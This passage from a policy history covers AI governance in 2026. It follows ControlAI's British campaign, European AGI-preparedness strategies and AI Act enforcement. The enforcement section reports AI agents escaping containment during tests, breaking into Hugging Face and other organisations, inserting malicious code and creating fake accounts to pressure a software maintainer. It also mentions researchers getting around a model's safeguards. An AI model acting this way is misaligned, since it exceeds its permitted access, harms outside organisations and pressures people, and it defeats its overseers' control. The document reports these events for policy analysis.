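About three people did the British work. Of the legislators who took a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, nearly half signed. That rate is impressive, but politicians who agree to discuss extinction with a campaign group are probably more sympathetic than those who never reply. On its website, ControlAI partly credits messages from the public for its support, but lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced only five to ten signatures by themselves.

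The total of 125 in May included 32 people in the devolved legislatures, which can't pass an AI law for the whole country. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest and cheapest. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they say so. Their ranking also depends on whom one counts. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 MPs in about 12 months in 2011 and 2012, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did in 16. But it had famous backers, a sympathetic press and a question that voters already understood, and ControlAI started with none of these.

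Meanwhile, companies were talking to ministers, who could introduce a law. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. The comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI mostly targeted ordinary members of Parliament. But the gap in access to ministers still helps to explain how a campaign could win so many supporters without changing government policy.

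### The AI bill that Britain did not pass

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. When ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, the government answered that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The government later wanted an international agreement before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

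On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. He said the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He argued that no country could do this alone and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). The government went from promising a law to arguing against one while the number of legislators supporting the campaign rose from zero to more than 125.

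Reynolds had some evidence for his worry. Officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator, and in 2026 AISI had early access to Mythos while the EU, which had a law, did not. But one model is weak evidence for a general rule, and most leading developers signed the EU code and still sell their models in Europe. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could set conditions for AI sold in Britain. A modest law, such as a duty to report serious incidents, would also give companies much less reason to leave than a licensing system.

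### Whether the campaign changed any law

ControlAI's supporters have tried to legislate without the government's support. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. The amendment would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

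In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence. It would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The bill defines the banned systems partly by their ability to neutralise or evade human authorities. A regulator would have to recognise that ability before the system was finished, which is presumably why the bill also restricts earlier steps. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills like this very rarely become law without government support.

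The briefings and signatures had changed no British law by early December 2026. The signatories also have disagreements that their signatures don't show. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include heavy investment in Britain's own AI. Some who signed because they feared extinction might not want Britain to join the AI race.

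The argument for collecting signatures is that a law usually needs supporters before anyone drafts it. Politicians who worry about AI may stay quiet if they think colleagues would laugh, and a list of 100 names removes that reason for silence. Supporters can then ask ministers questions and secure time for debate. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice after the campaign began. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports the campaign, was due to lead a Commons debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first of its kind there.

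British climate policy offers a precedent. Friends of the Earth began its campaign for a climate law in 2005, and 412 MPs eventually signed a parliamentary motion supporting it. Signing a motion commits an MP to very little, but the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the campaign, and a coalition of more than 100 organisations backed it. ControlAI has shown that it can persuade individual politicians, but it has no comparable support outside Parliament.

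The best evidence that ControlAI influenced the government is the government's choice of bill. In October 2026 ministers said they would consider using the cyber security bill to deal with the risk of losing control of AI, seven months after Sobel had tried to use it for that purpose. They may have got the idea from Sobel's amendment, but the bill was also the obvious one to use, and by then they had the summer's incidents to respond to. The only new amendment that the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November was about whether the bill should cover government services. If ministers later adopt Sobel's proposed emergency power to shut down data centres, ControlAI will have a much stronger claim to have influenced them, because few others had asked for that power.

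## 2026: the case for preparing Europe for AGI

By 2026 the EU already had binding duties for the most capable models, and few European governments wanted more. Much of the field began asking leaders instead for a strategy to prepare for AGI by securing computing power, access to the best models and something to bargain with. A minister who cared only about growth could agree to much of this, so it was the kind of overlap with governments' own priorities that Whittlestone had recommended.

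### How ready Europe was

In December 2025, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork for this case. Most of its 11 authors worked at RAND, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) or a university. They thought AGI, in the looser sense of AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

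To get that range, they gathered existing forecasts from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They then asked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would make AGI implausible any time soon. They concluded that near-term AGI was likely enough for governments to plan for it. The method suits that modest conclusion but would be a poor way to predict a date, because it inherits any biases the forecasters had. The main review, of about 300 sources, covered only publications in English, even though the study assesses whether 27 governments are prepared.

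Negele and colleagues judged Europe's preparedness by whether its governments could follow progress at the frontier, its position in the AI supply chain, and whether its policies were adequate. Europe did badly on all three. It hosted 5% of the world's AI computing power, its companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, and electricity cost much more than in the United States. Business adoption of AI was closer to the American level. Negele and colleagues feared that Europe would have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic marginalisation.

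Their main request was for Ursula von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" modelled on Draghi's report on competitiveness. A lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would write it with a small team, ideally within six months, and present it to national leaders. Draghi's report had changed what EU leaders talked about, which a think tank's list of measures rarely does. Von der Leyen also seemed receptive. In 2025 she had said the EU once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026.

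Finding the lead author would have been hard, since few European politicians have technical credibility in AI. The Centre for Future Generations started with government staff instead. Its separate list of policy options included hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, because officials could not carry out the other recommendations well without their help.

### The Europe 2031 scenario

Negele and Juijn also helped write *Europe 2031*, which reached far more people. It came out on 11 June 2026 as an 18,000-word story about a Commission official who can't persuade her bosses to take AI seriously, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Negele had complained of a "translation barrier" between Brussels and San Francisco, and the group used fiction to try to get past it. The writer Tom Chivers turned their dry scenario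 into prose.

In the story, Germany and France propose in 2027 to require critical public services to use European AI. When a wave of ransomware attacks hits, the organisations that have already switched have defences too weak to stop it. In 2029 the United States, short of computing power, rations its best AI by country and halves the allocation for most European countries. By 2031 the US government is demanding control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips and Europe's only remaining source of strong leverage.

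The authors don't present this as a prediction. Each event is plausible, but the ending depends on many of them happening in roughly this order and on European leaders failing every time. A story can show how one bad decision might lead to another, but not how likely the whole sequence is. Readers may forget this after following a sympathetic character for 18,000 words.

*Europe 2031* says in its backstory that data-protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier AI systems, and that few of them can code. Its summary gives no figures. If these claims are right, governments could cheaply close part of the gap in officials' understanding of what they regulate by letting them use the products.

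### Why computing power might matter for safety

*Europe 2031* was written by people who believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, yet it is almost entirely about European sovereignty. It argues that Europe must keep its "agency and leverage" if it is to reduce AI risks or do anything else. Juijn was more specific, telling Science|Business that the AI Act works because American companies don't want to lose European customers, and that they will have less reason to keep those customers if computing power becomes very scarce.

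Suppose an American company can serve 100 million users, 20 million of them in Europe. If nobody else is waiting for the service, leaving Europe costs it a fifth of its business, so it will probably accept European safety rules. If another 20 million people elsewhere would pay the same price, leaving costs it almost nothing, and threatening to shut it out would give the EU little leverage.

This is a serious challenge to the "Brussels effect", though it depends on the shortage lasting. A company that left would also lose its European customers to a competitor, which might keep them after the shortage ended.

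The scenario's main recommendation is to bring tens of gigawatts of computing power to Europe. American companies would help build the data centres, on terms that kept the centres under European jurisdiction and guaranteed Europe access to frontier AI. Germany, France and the Netherlands would also form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each has something the AI industry needs, and together they could ask for access or for safer models. The remaining proposals concern robotics, a positive vision of AI, and Danish-style labour rules that make it easier to dismiss workers but give them generous support and retraining.

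### The American order of 12 June

The day after the scenario appeared, an order from the American government brought it a great deal of publicity. Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

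Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The company thought this a poor reason to withdraw a commercial product.

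AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the order as the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order letting developers volunteer new models for government vetting.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations first, after government approval on 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing wider access with officials, including for foreign partners.

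Jahangir noted that the scenario had set such a restriction in 2029. The resemblance is loose. In the scenario, the United States rations scarce computing power among countries for years, while the real order responded to a security report, cut off Americans too and lasted less than three weeks. But critics could no longer dismiss the scenario's premise, because one letter from Washington had cut off every European customer's access to a model within hours, and no European government had a say.

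The order is also awkward for the British argument that a law on frontier AI could cost the country access to American models. British users lost access to Fable even though Britain had no such law and AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before the launch.

### What the AI Office's experts recommended

The AI Office's job is to help Europe build AI as well as to supervise companies. On 15 July it published advice from more than 100 experts on how to do the former, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts came from AI developers, investment firms, universities and think tanks, and met with officials from the Commission and national governments.

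The experts met in April, so their concern about access predated the scenario and the American order. They considered older models an imperfect substitute for the best ones and thought the next one or two years could be decisive. Their most urgent priorities were computing power and the energy to run it. They also wanted more investment for growing companies, clearer law on training data, and better ways to attract and keep talent.

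The experts saw "substantial leverage" in Europe's market size, regulatory strength and industry. They were more optimistic about its bargaining position than Negele and colleagues, who found that Europe's main levers gave it limited influence. The two views are partly compatible, because a large market gives Europe influence over companies that want more customers but much less over a government that invokes national security.

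The report does not represent the Commission's official position. Some of the experts also had a stake in the advice, since European developers and investors would like cheaper computing power and more capital. Still, the AI Office promised to rank the recommendations and work with others to carry them out, which gave them a better chance of being adopted than most think-tank proposals have.

### The September strategy

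The most detailed plan was *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera et al., 2026), written between May and September of that year. It has one part for senior politicians and another for the staff who would have to carry it out. Monika Schnitzer chairs Germany's council of economic experts. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, who had been a vice-chair for the code of practice, was the editorial lead and settled disagreements about the content.

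The strategy's three pillars are access to frontier AI, economic strength and safety. Europe could secure access by building its own frontier models or by getting guarantees that it can use foreign ones. The group concentrated on guarantees because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. The group left out several important subjects, including military AI, education, the environment and how to share the gains from AI.

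*A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group wanted Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity to rise from about 5% to 15% by 2030. That would take much more than tripling Europe's capacity, because the world total is growing too. If the world total grew fourfold by 2030, Europe would need twelve times its present capacity. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which would leave Europe's share at about 5% if the rest of the world also tripled its capacity.

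The group also wanted willing countries to form an alliance and use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all ASML. Europe could withhold machines, but it has less leverage than it seems to because Washington has some control over where they go. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules also reach some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology.

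### The same people in several documents

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, heavily influenced the scenario's storyline and was a research lead for the strategy. Privitera gave feedback on the scenario before editing the strategy. Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) co-wrote the 2025 study and sat on the strategy's senior council. Max Reddel, who also co-wrote the study, directs Arq, which paid some of the scenario's costs without naming its own funders. His colleague Marietta Angeli was a special adviser to the strategy.

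An official who read all three texts should therefore not treat them as three independent opinions. But the strategy also involved people from well outside the field, including the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar. Another adviser came from the General Catalyst Institute, whose parent firm had led the campaign to delay the AI Act. Contributors did not have to endorse every recommendation, but a proposal for stricter model testing would probably not have attracted such a group.

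Contributors from industry could comment but not vote. The project took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions, though this does not rule out money from foundations.

### Whether American data centres would make Europe more dependent

Some of the strongest doubts came from inside the field. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society and five co-researchers warned that Europe might become dependent on American companies through "gifts", according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. A company might offer to build a data centre or sign a deal for access to its models, and Europe would gradually lose the ability to manage without that company. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* similarly warned that American private investment in European AI infrastructure might prevent wider access to it.

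In its cloud proposal, the Commission argued that "sovereign" cloud services from American companies are still subject to foreign laws and that someone could still disrupt them. Juijn replied that he would also prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power, but no longer thought that feasible. He said Europe should build its own cloud industry and use American companies in the meantime.

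The June order supports the critics on this point. Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable 5 from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so an American-owned data centre in Spain could not have kept serving it. A contract would not have helped much either, because an American company can't promise to disobey its government. Hosting the chips would be more useful if Europe could run other models on them in an emergency. To guarantee access to American models, Europe would need a promise from the US government. The recommendations are more convincing as a way to bargain for that promise than as a substitute for it.

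### Whether joining the race would increase the risk

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute had rejected the scenario's data centres on safety grounds. More computing power lets companies train more capable models sooner. Europe may also be less willing to slow AI down after spending hundreds of billions on it, since governments often regulate an industry gently when they own part of it.

Supporters can answer that they are mostly not proposing a new competitor. Juijn told Science|Business that Europe should assume it has lost the contest to build large language models, and the September strategy also puts foreign models first. If American companies would otherwise build the same data centres in Texas, building them in Europe adds nothing to the world's total and gives a more cautious government some control over them.

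That reply works only if the data centres would be built anyway. The scenario also calls for targeted energy policy and much faster permits, which would remove obstacles that now slow construction. Some of the capacity would probably not be built without these measures, and Uuk's objection applies to that part.

Supporters also assume that Europe would use its leverage for safety, but it might seek cheaper access or lower tariffs instead. A government could more easily explain those gains to voters than an extra month of testing in California. The case would be stronger if the proposed coalition agreed on its safety demands before it gained leverage.

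### Whether Europe needs the best models at all

Calcara (2026), of the Free University of Brussels, argued that most of the value in AI was moving from frontier models to applications. On this view, Europe should use its industrial data and trusted regulation to build good products for particular sectors, and secure the inputs it needs without copying the whole industry. For example, a hospital that uses last year's model well may gain more than one that has the newest model but no staff trained to use it.

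The June order gives this argument some support. If the hiring firm in Ghent had just moved its tool to Fable 5, it could have gone back to an older Anthropic model the same day and probably noticed little difference. A bank defending itself against hackers is in a worse position, because the hackers may have the newest tools. So being 6 to 12 months behind matters a great deal for some uses and hardly at all for others.

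The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Calcara also wants secure access to critical inputs, and the scenario recommends concentrating on robotics and industrial AI. They disagree mainly about how fast the gap between old and new models will grow. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a company that uses older AI may be unable to compete with one whose AI does the work of thousands of skilled workers. If progress slows, the spending on data centres will look like a mistake.

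### The case for and against a European frontier model

The best argument for building a European frontier model is that no foreign government could switch it off. It would also let European safety researchers study such a model from the inside and give more Europeans the experience that the AI Office has struggled to recruit. The AI Office's experts suggested backing a few high-risk projects, including alternatives to today's methods. One candidate is the French researcher Yann LeCun's "world models", which are meant to represent the physical environment and could help robots. Juijn also supports such projects, as long as Europe doesn't depend on their success.

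The main argument against is the cost. Juijn said that large American cloud companies were spending about €200 billion on AI data centres in a single quarter of 2026, as much as the Commission hoped to raise for data centres by 2036. In February, the Polish Institute of International Affairs had complained in *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026) that EU strategy already largely copied the American model with far less investment. An underfunded project could be the worst option, since it would use up money and talent and still leave Europe buying American models.

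Tarkowski and Sieker made a different proposal in *Public AI Policy Brief*. They thought Europe risked "spending billions while reinforcing dependence", and wanted publicly accountable AI instead, with the EU's planned Frontier AI Initiative providing computing power for open-source models. Once people have downloaded an open model, no company or government can withdraw it. That protects users from losing access, but it troubles those worried about extreme risk, because the model could turn out to be dangerous.

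### The October letter

On 15 October, 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and business leaders sent their own appeal to the EU's 27 national leaders and to the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) also warned that Europe was falling behind and lacked capital and computing power. Its five priorities, which did not include safety, were simpler rules, help for growing companies, more investment, better institutions for talent and a strategy "to compete and win".

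The signatories included LeCun and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*). They asked for a dedicated AI budget and a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that firms could choose instead of the 27 national ones. The timing was sensible because governments were negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The signatories would themselves benefit from much of what they asked for.

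If they wanted to simplify the AI Act, they may have had the wrong target. RAND found that the burden companies complain about came more from the combined effect of the GDPR, industry-specific rules and national policies than from the Act itself.

The letter shows the danger of arguing for safety through competitiveness. Leaders who accept that Europe is losing a race can conclude either that it needs leverage to make AI safer or that it needs fewer rules. Lovable's Anton Osika sat on the September strategy's council, and his company's chief executive signed the October letter, so some of the same people evidently found both conclusions acceptable. A minister short of money and time would probably find the letter's requests easier to grant than the strategy's.

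### What governments had adopted by December

By early December 2026, most of the EU's response was still at the proposal stage. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in June, would speed up permits for data centres and sort cloud and AI services for the public sector into four levels of sovereignty. The act still needed approval from Parliament and the Council. According to ICLE, an American policy institute, 25 heads of European cloud companies had already called for strict ownership and control requirements. Such requirements would reduce dependence but also keep out those companies' competitors.

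In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, after France dropped its initial opposition. Brookings saw the disagreement as a sign of European fragmentation. Joining gave the EU a place in discussions about supply, but the US government, which leads the group, had just cut off the EU's access to Fable 5. Some of the scenario's authors had already helped write the German and Dutch AI strategies.

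On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave von der Leyen a blueprint with ten initiatives, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He had planned to report the following March but brought the work forward because AI was advancing so fast. In Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), he said Europe had a year to a year and a half to catch up, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.

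The blueprint came out eleven weeks after the September strategy and has the same target, 15% of the world's computing power by 2030. Such a specific match is fairly good evidence that Snabe's team had read the strategy, though they could also have got 15% by tripling Europe's 5% share, since the Commission had proposed in June to triple data centre capacity.

Cuomo (2026) reported in *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* that von der Leyen called the recommendations concrete and far-sighted. The Commission promised only to review them. A week earlier, in a draft law on quantum computing, it had proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to invest in European technology.

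Von der Leyen does not appear to have commissioned the AGI Preparedness Report that Negele and colleagues requested. Snabe's blueprint resembled the requested report in that a prominent outsider wrote it quickly at the Commission's request. But it covered the use of AI in hospitals, factories and farms, and the industry Europe would need for that. Its principles included preserving human agency, but that is not a plan for what governments should do if AGI arrives.

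## August to December 2026: the AI Act is enforced after serious incidents

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. In the two weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their AI agents had attacked other organisations. The AI Office therefore had serious cases to deal with before it had used its powers, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the attacks.

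### The incidents

According to EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had reached the public internet during a training exercise, coordinated with one another and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests, McNeil reported. Neither company had planned the attacks.

In the third case, a government body, AISI, ran the test. It reported that an Anthropic model it was testing in July had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

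It is unclear how much of this affected Europe. EUalive carried a report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. According to Uuk, an open letter from safety organisations claimed that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. In November the Commission was still asking the companies whether the incidents had affected the EU, apparently because officials couldn't find out on their own.

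### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office normally starts with a request for information, which companies have to answer. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials can also interview staff, evaluate a model and demand specific safety measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that they can carry out such evaluations before a model's release and restrict its access to the European market.

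The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which would hurt but not ruin it. Losing its European customers would probably cost it more. But the Commission would hesitate to take a model off the European market, because every European business that had built something on it would lose access too.

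The AI Office also opened several ways for outsiders to give it information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The firm in Ghent from the hiring example could use the reporting channel if its American supplier refused to explain what the model could do. The AI Office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, filling a post that had still been vacant in autumn 2025.

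### What it did with these powers

| When | Who received requests | What the Commission wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release |
| Late August | More than 30 AI companies | How they comply with copyright rules |
| October and November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Every case in which a model escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since |

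The AI Office had supervised companies in a "very cooperative" way until 24 August, when the first requests went out under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that the requests were less simple than the title suggested.

Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, did not at first name the companies that had received the safety questions. She told Euractiv that some developers had not been sent any because the AI Office was already in close contact with them. The news service MLex later identified OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as recipients, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in a podcast, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Meta was an obvious choice, since it had refused to sign the code of practice. In October Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese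 companies had also received binding requests, Inside IT reported.

The August questions were general, and the AI Office might well have asked them without the incidents. For example, it asked how companies deal with safety recommendations from outsiders, a sensible question for any developer. The later questions were about the break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

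An official has to know what is missing from a company's documents to judge them insufficient. The AI Office's scientific panel helped by contributing questions after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. That is a more specialised question than whether a company has a security policy. A developer that can't follow what its agents are doing may learn about an escape only when the victim contacts it.

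On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the AI Office had asked many questions but had not publicly accused anyone of breaking the law.

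The Commission's competition cases often take years, but even four months is slow for an AI regulator, because a developer may have replaced the model and safeguards in question while officials are still reading about them. One remedy would be to place evaluators inside companies, where they could watch a problem develop. The AI Office was looking for experts to advise it on such "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

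### Whether the law covers a model still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, presumably so that researchers can experiment without documenting every failed prototype. This exemption makes sense as long as a model under test can't reach anyone outside the laboratory, but in July several models under test reached people outside it.

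Lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption puts such tests outside the AI Office's authority, according to Constantin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as an open question about models that escape from tests. Despite the exemption, the Act still covers testing "in real-world conditions", but it uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and the agents' escape was unplanned.

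People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might argue, for instance, that OpenAI and Anthropic must properly assess and reduce systemic risks because they already sell models in Europe. Both companies also signed the code of practice, which requires their safety frameworks to take internal models into account. If agents escaped because a company's framework was poor, the Commission could penalise the company for the framework rather than for the test.

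OpenAI's behaviour gives this argument a little support. Euractiv had reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. OpenAI would have had less reason to do so if it were certain the Act didn't apply, though it may just have been careful.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that a company uses only internally and may never release. The Act's explanatory text partly supports this, because it excludes a purely internal model only if its use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect anyone's rights. A model that helps build next year's commercial model might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into a hospital's records would fail the second.

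The Commission would have much less power over a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe. Suppose such a company's agents escaped in California and damaged a hospital's computers in Lyon. The AI Office would have no product to withdraw from the European market, and the company could argue that it had never put a model on that market. French prosecutors could investigate the hacking, but laws against hacking generally require intent, and nobody at the company would have intended an attack.

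Jahangir reported in October that "scientific advisors" wanted stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe, but did not say which body they belonged to. It could have been the AI Act's scientific panel, which had just met Virkkunen, or the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises on all areas of science and published a statement on AI a month later. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, while the chief advisors can only recommend policy.

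Better oversight of internal models would require both a new definition and a way for the AI Office to learn that a model exists before a company sells it. Either the company or an insider would have to report the model, so the whistleblower tool may be more useful here than it looks.

### Whether better enforcement would be enough

At a summit in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. She has an institutional reason to say so, because the Commission had just spent months persuading Parliament and governments to simplify the Act, and a request for new rules would reopen that argument. She also has a legal argument, since developers of the most capable models already have to reduce systemic risks.

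Axel Voss, who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the problem is enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports his complaints that enforcement fell short of what he wanted and that companies were not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models. It also reports that an ally of von der Leyen criticised how slowly the Commission was enforcing the Act and how few resources it had given the job. Voss and Virkkunen could both be right, because a good law achieves little if a safety unit of about 40 people can't keep up with the companies.

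Several safety organisations sided with Voss. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow up the requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removing models from the market, as Uuk reported. Two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also asked for ways to check what companies declare, for example about computing power and test results. This request is more useful than a demand for quick fines, because a regulator that can't verify a company's answers will have trouble defending a fine in court.

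Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, were concerned that even perfect enforcement would not compensate victims. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and wiped the job applications held by the firm in Ghent, the Commission could fine the developer, but the firm would not receive any of the money. To get compensation, the firm would have to sue the developer, with which it has no contract. It would usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the damage, and the records that might prove it would be on the developer's servers.

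Benifei spoke on the podcast about the gap left when the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025. But bringing the directive back might not help the firm in Ghent, because the directive's rules on evidence covered high-risk systems, and an agent in a training exercise may not be one.

A new law could instead make developers pay for any harm their agents cause outsiders during tests, even if the developers were not careless. European countries already treat some dangerous activities this way. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and companies would have a strong financial reason to build better containment. However, the law might discourage realistic tests, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. It would also have to settle who pays when one organisation builds a model and another tests it, as in the British case, where Anthropic had built the model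 and AISI was running the test.

Most of this account of the dispute comes from Uuk, whose employer has lobbied for strict rules since 2021. He is well informed, but he has little reason to emphasize the members of Parliament who think the current law goes too far.

### Von der Leyen and the Commission's advisers

In her State of the Union speech in September, Ursula von der Leyen warned that more capable models could enable hacking on a scale nobody had imagined. Uuk told Jahangir that von der Leyen also mentioned agents escaping their environments and inserting malicious code, and the possibility of systems that improve themselves. Agents had escaped and inserted malicious code that summer, and self-improvement is one of the AGI field's oldest worries.

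On 16 November the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" for AI and advised the EU not to weaken its existing laws. The advice contrasted with the previous year, when leaders had mostly talked about simplification.

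The advisers thought lower-risk uses could go ahead faster, while uses that were high-risk, very autonomous or hard to reverse needed stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They did not ask for a general pause. An agent controlling a power grid, for example, would need much more testing than a spelling checker. It is sensible to consider whether a use can be reversed as well as how likely it is to cause harm, and organisations that work on extinction risk have long argued for this.

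They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on its developers or on non-European countries. They wanted it to learn from near misses as well as accidents. Aviation has improved its safety partly by collecting reports of near misses, but AI developers have less reason to volunteer theirs, because a competitor or a prosecutor may read them. The Commission is free to ignore the Ethics Advice Mechanism's independent advice. Many of these recommendations also still need money and staff.

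The Commission also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk. Virkkunen argued that the incidents often crossed borders and would probably happen again. Signatories of the November open letter asked the EU to support a similar Canadian idea, a "Technology Stability Board" for AI. American participation seemed unlikely because President Trump had called AI's existential risks a "hoax". After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with American legislators, though she expected it to take time.

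### More cautious views from CEPS and Ifri

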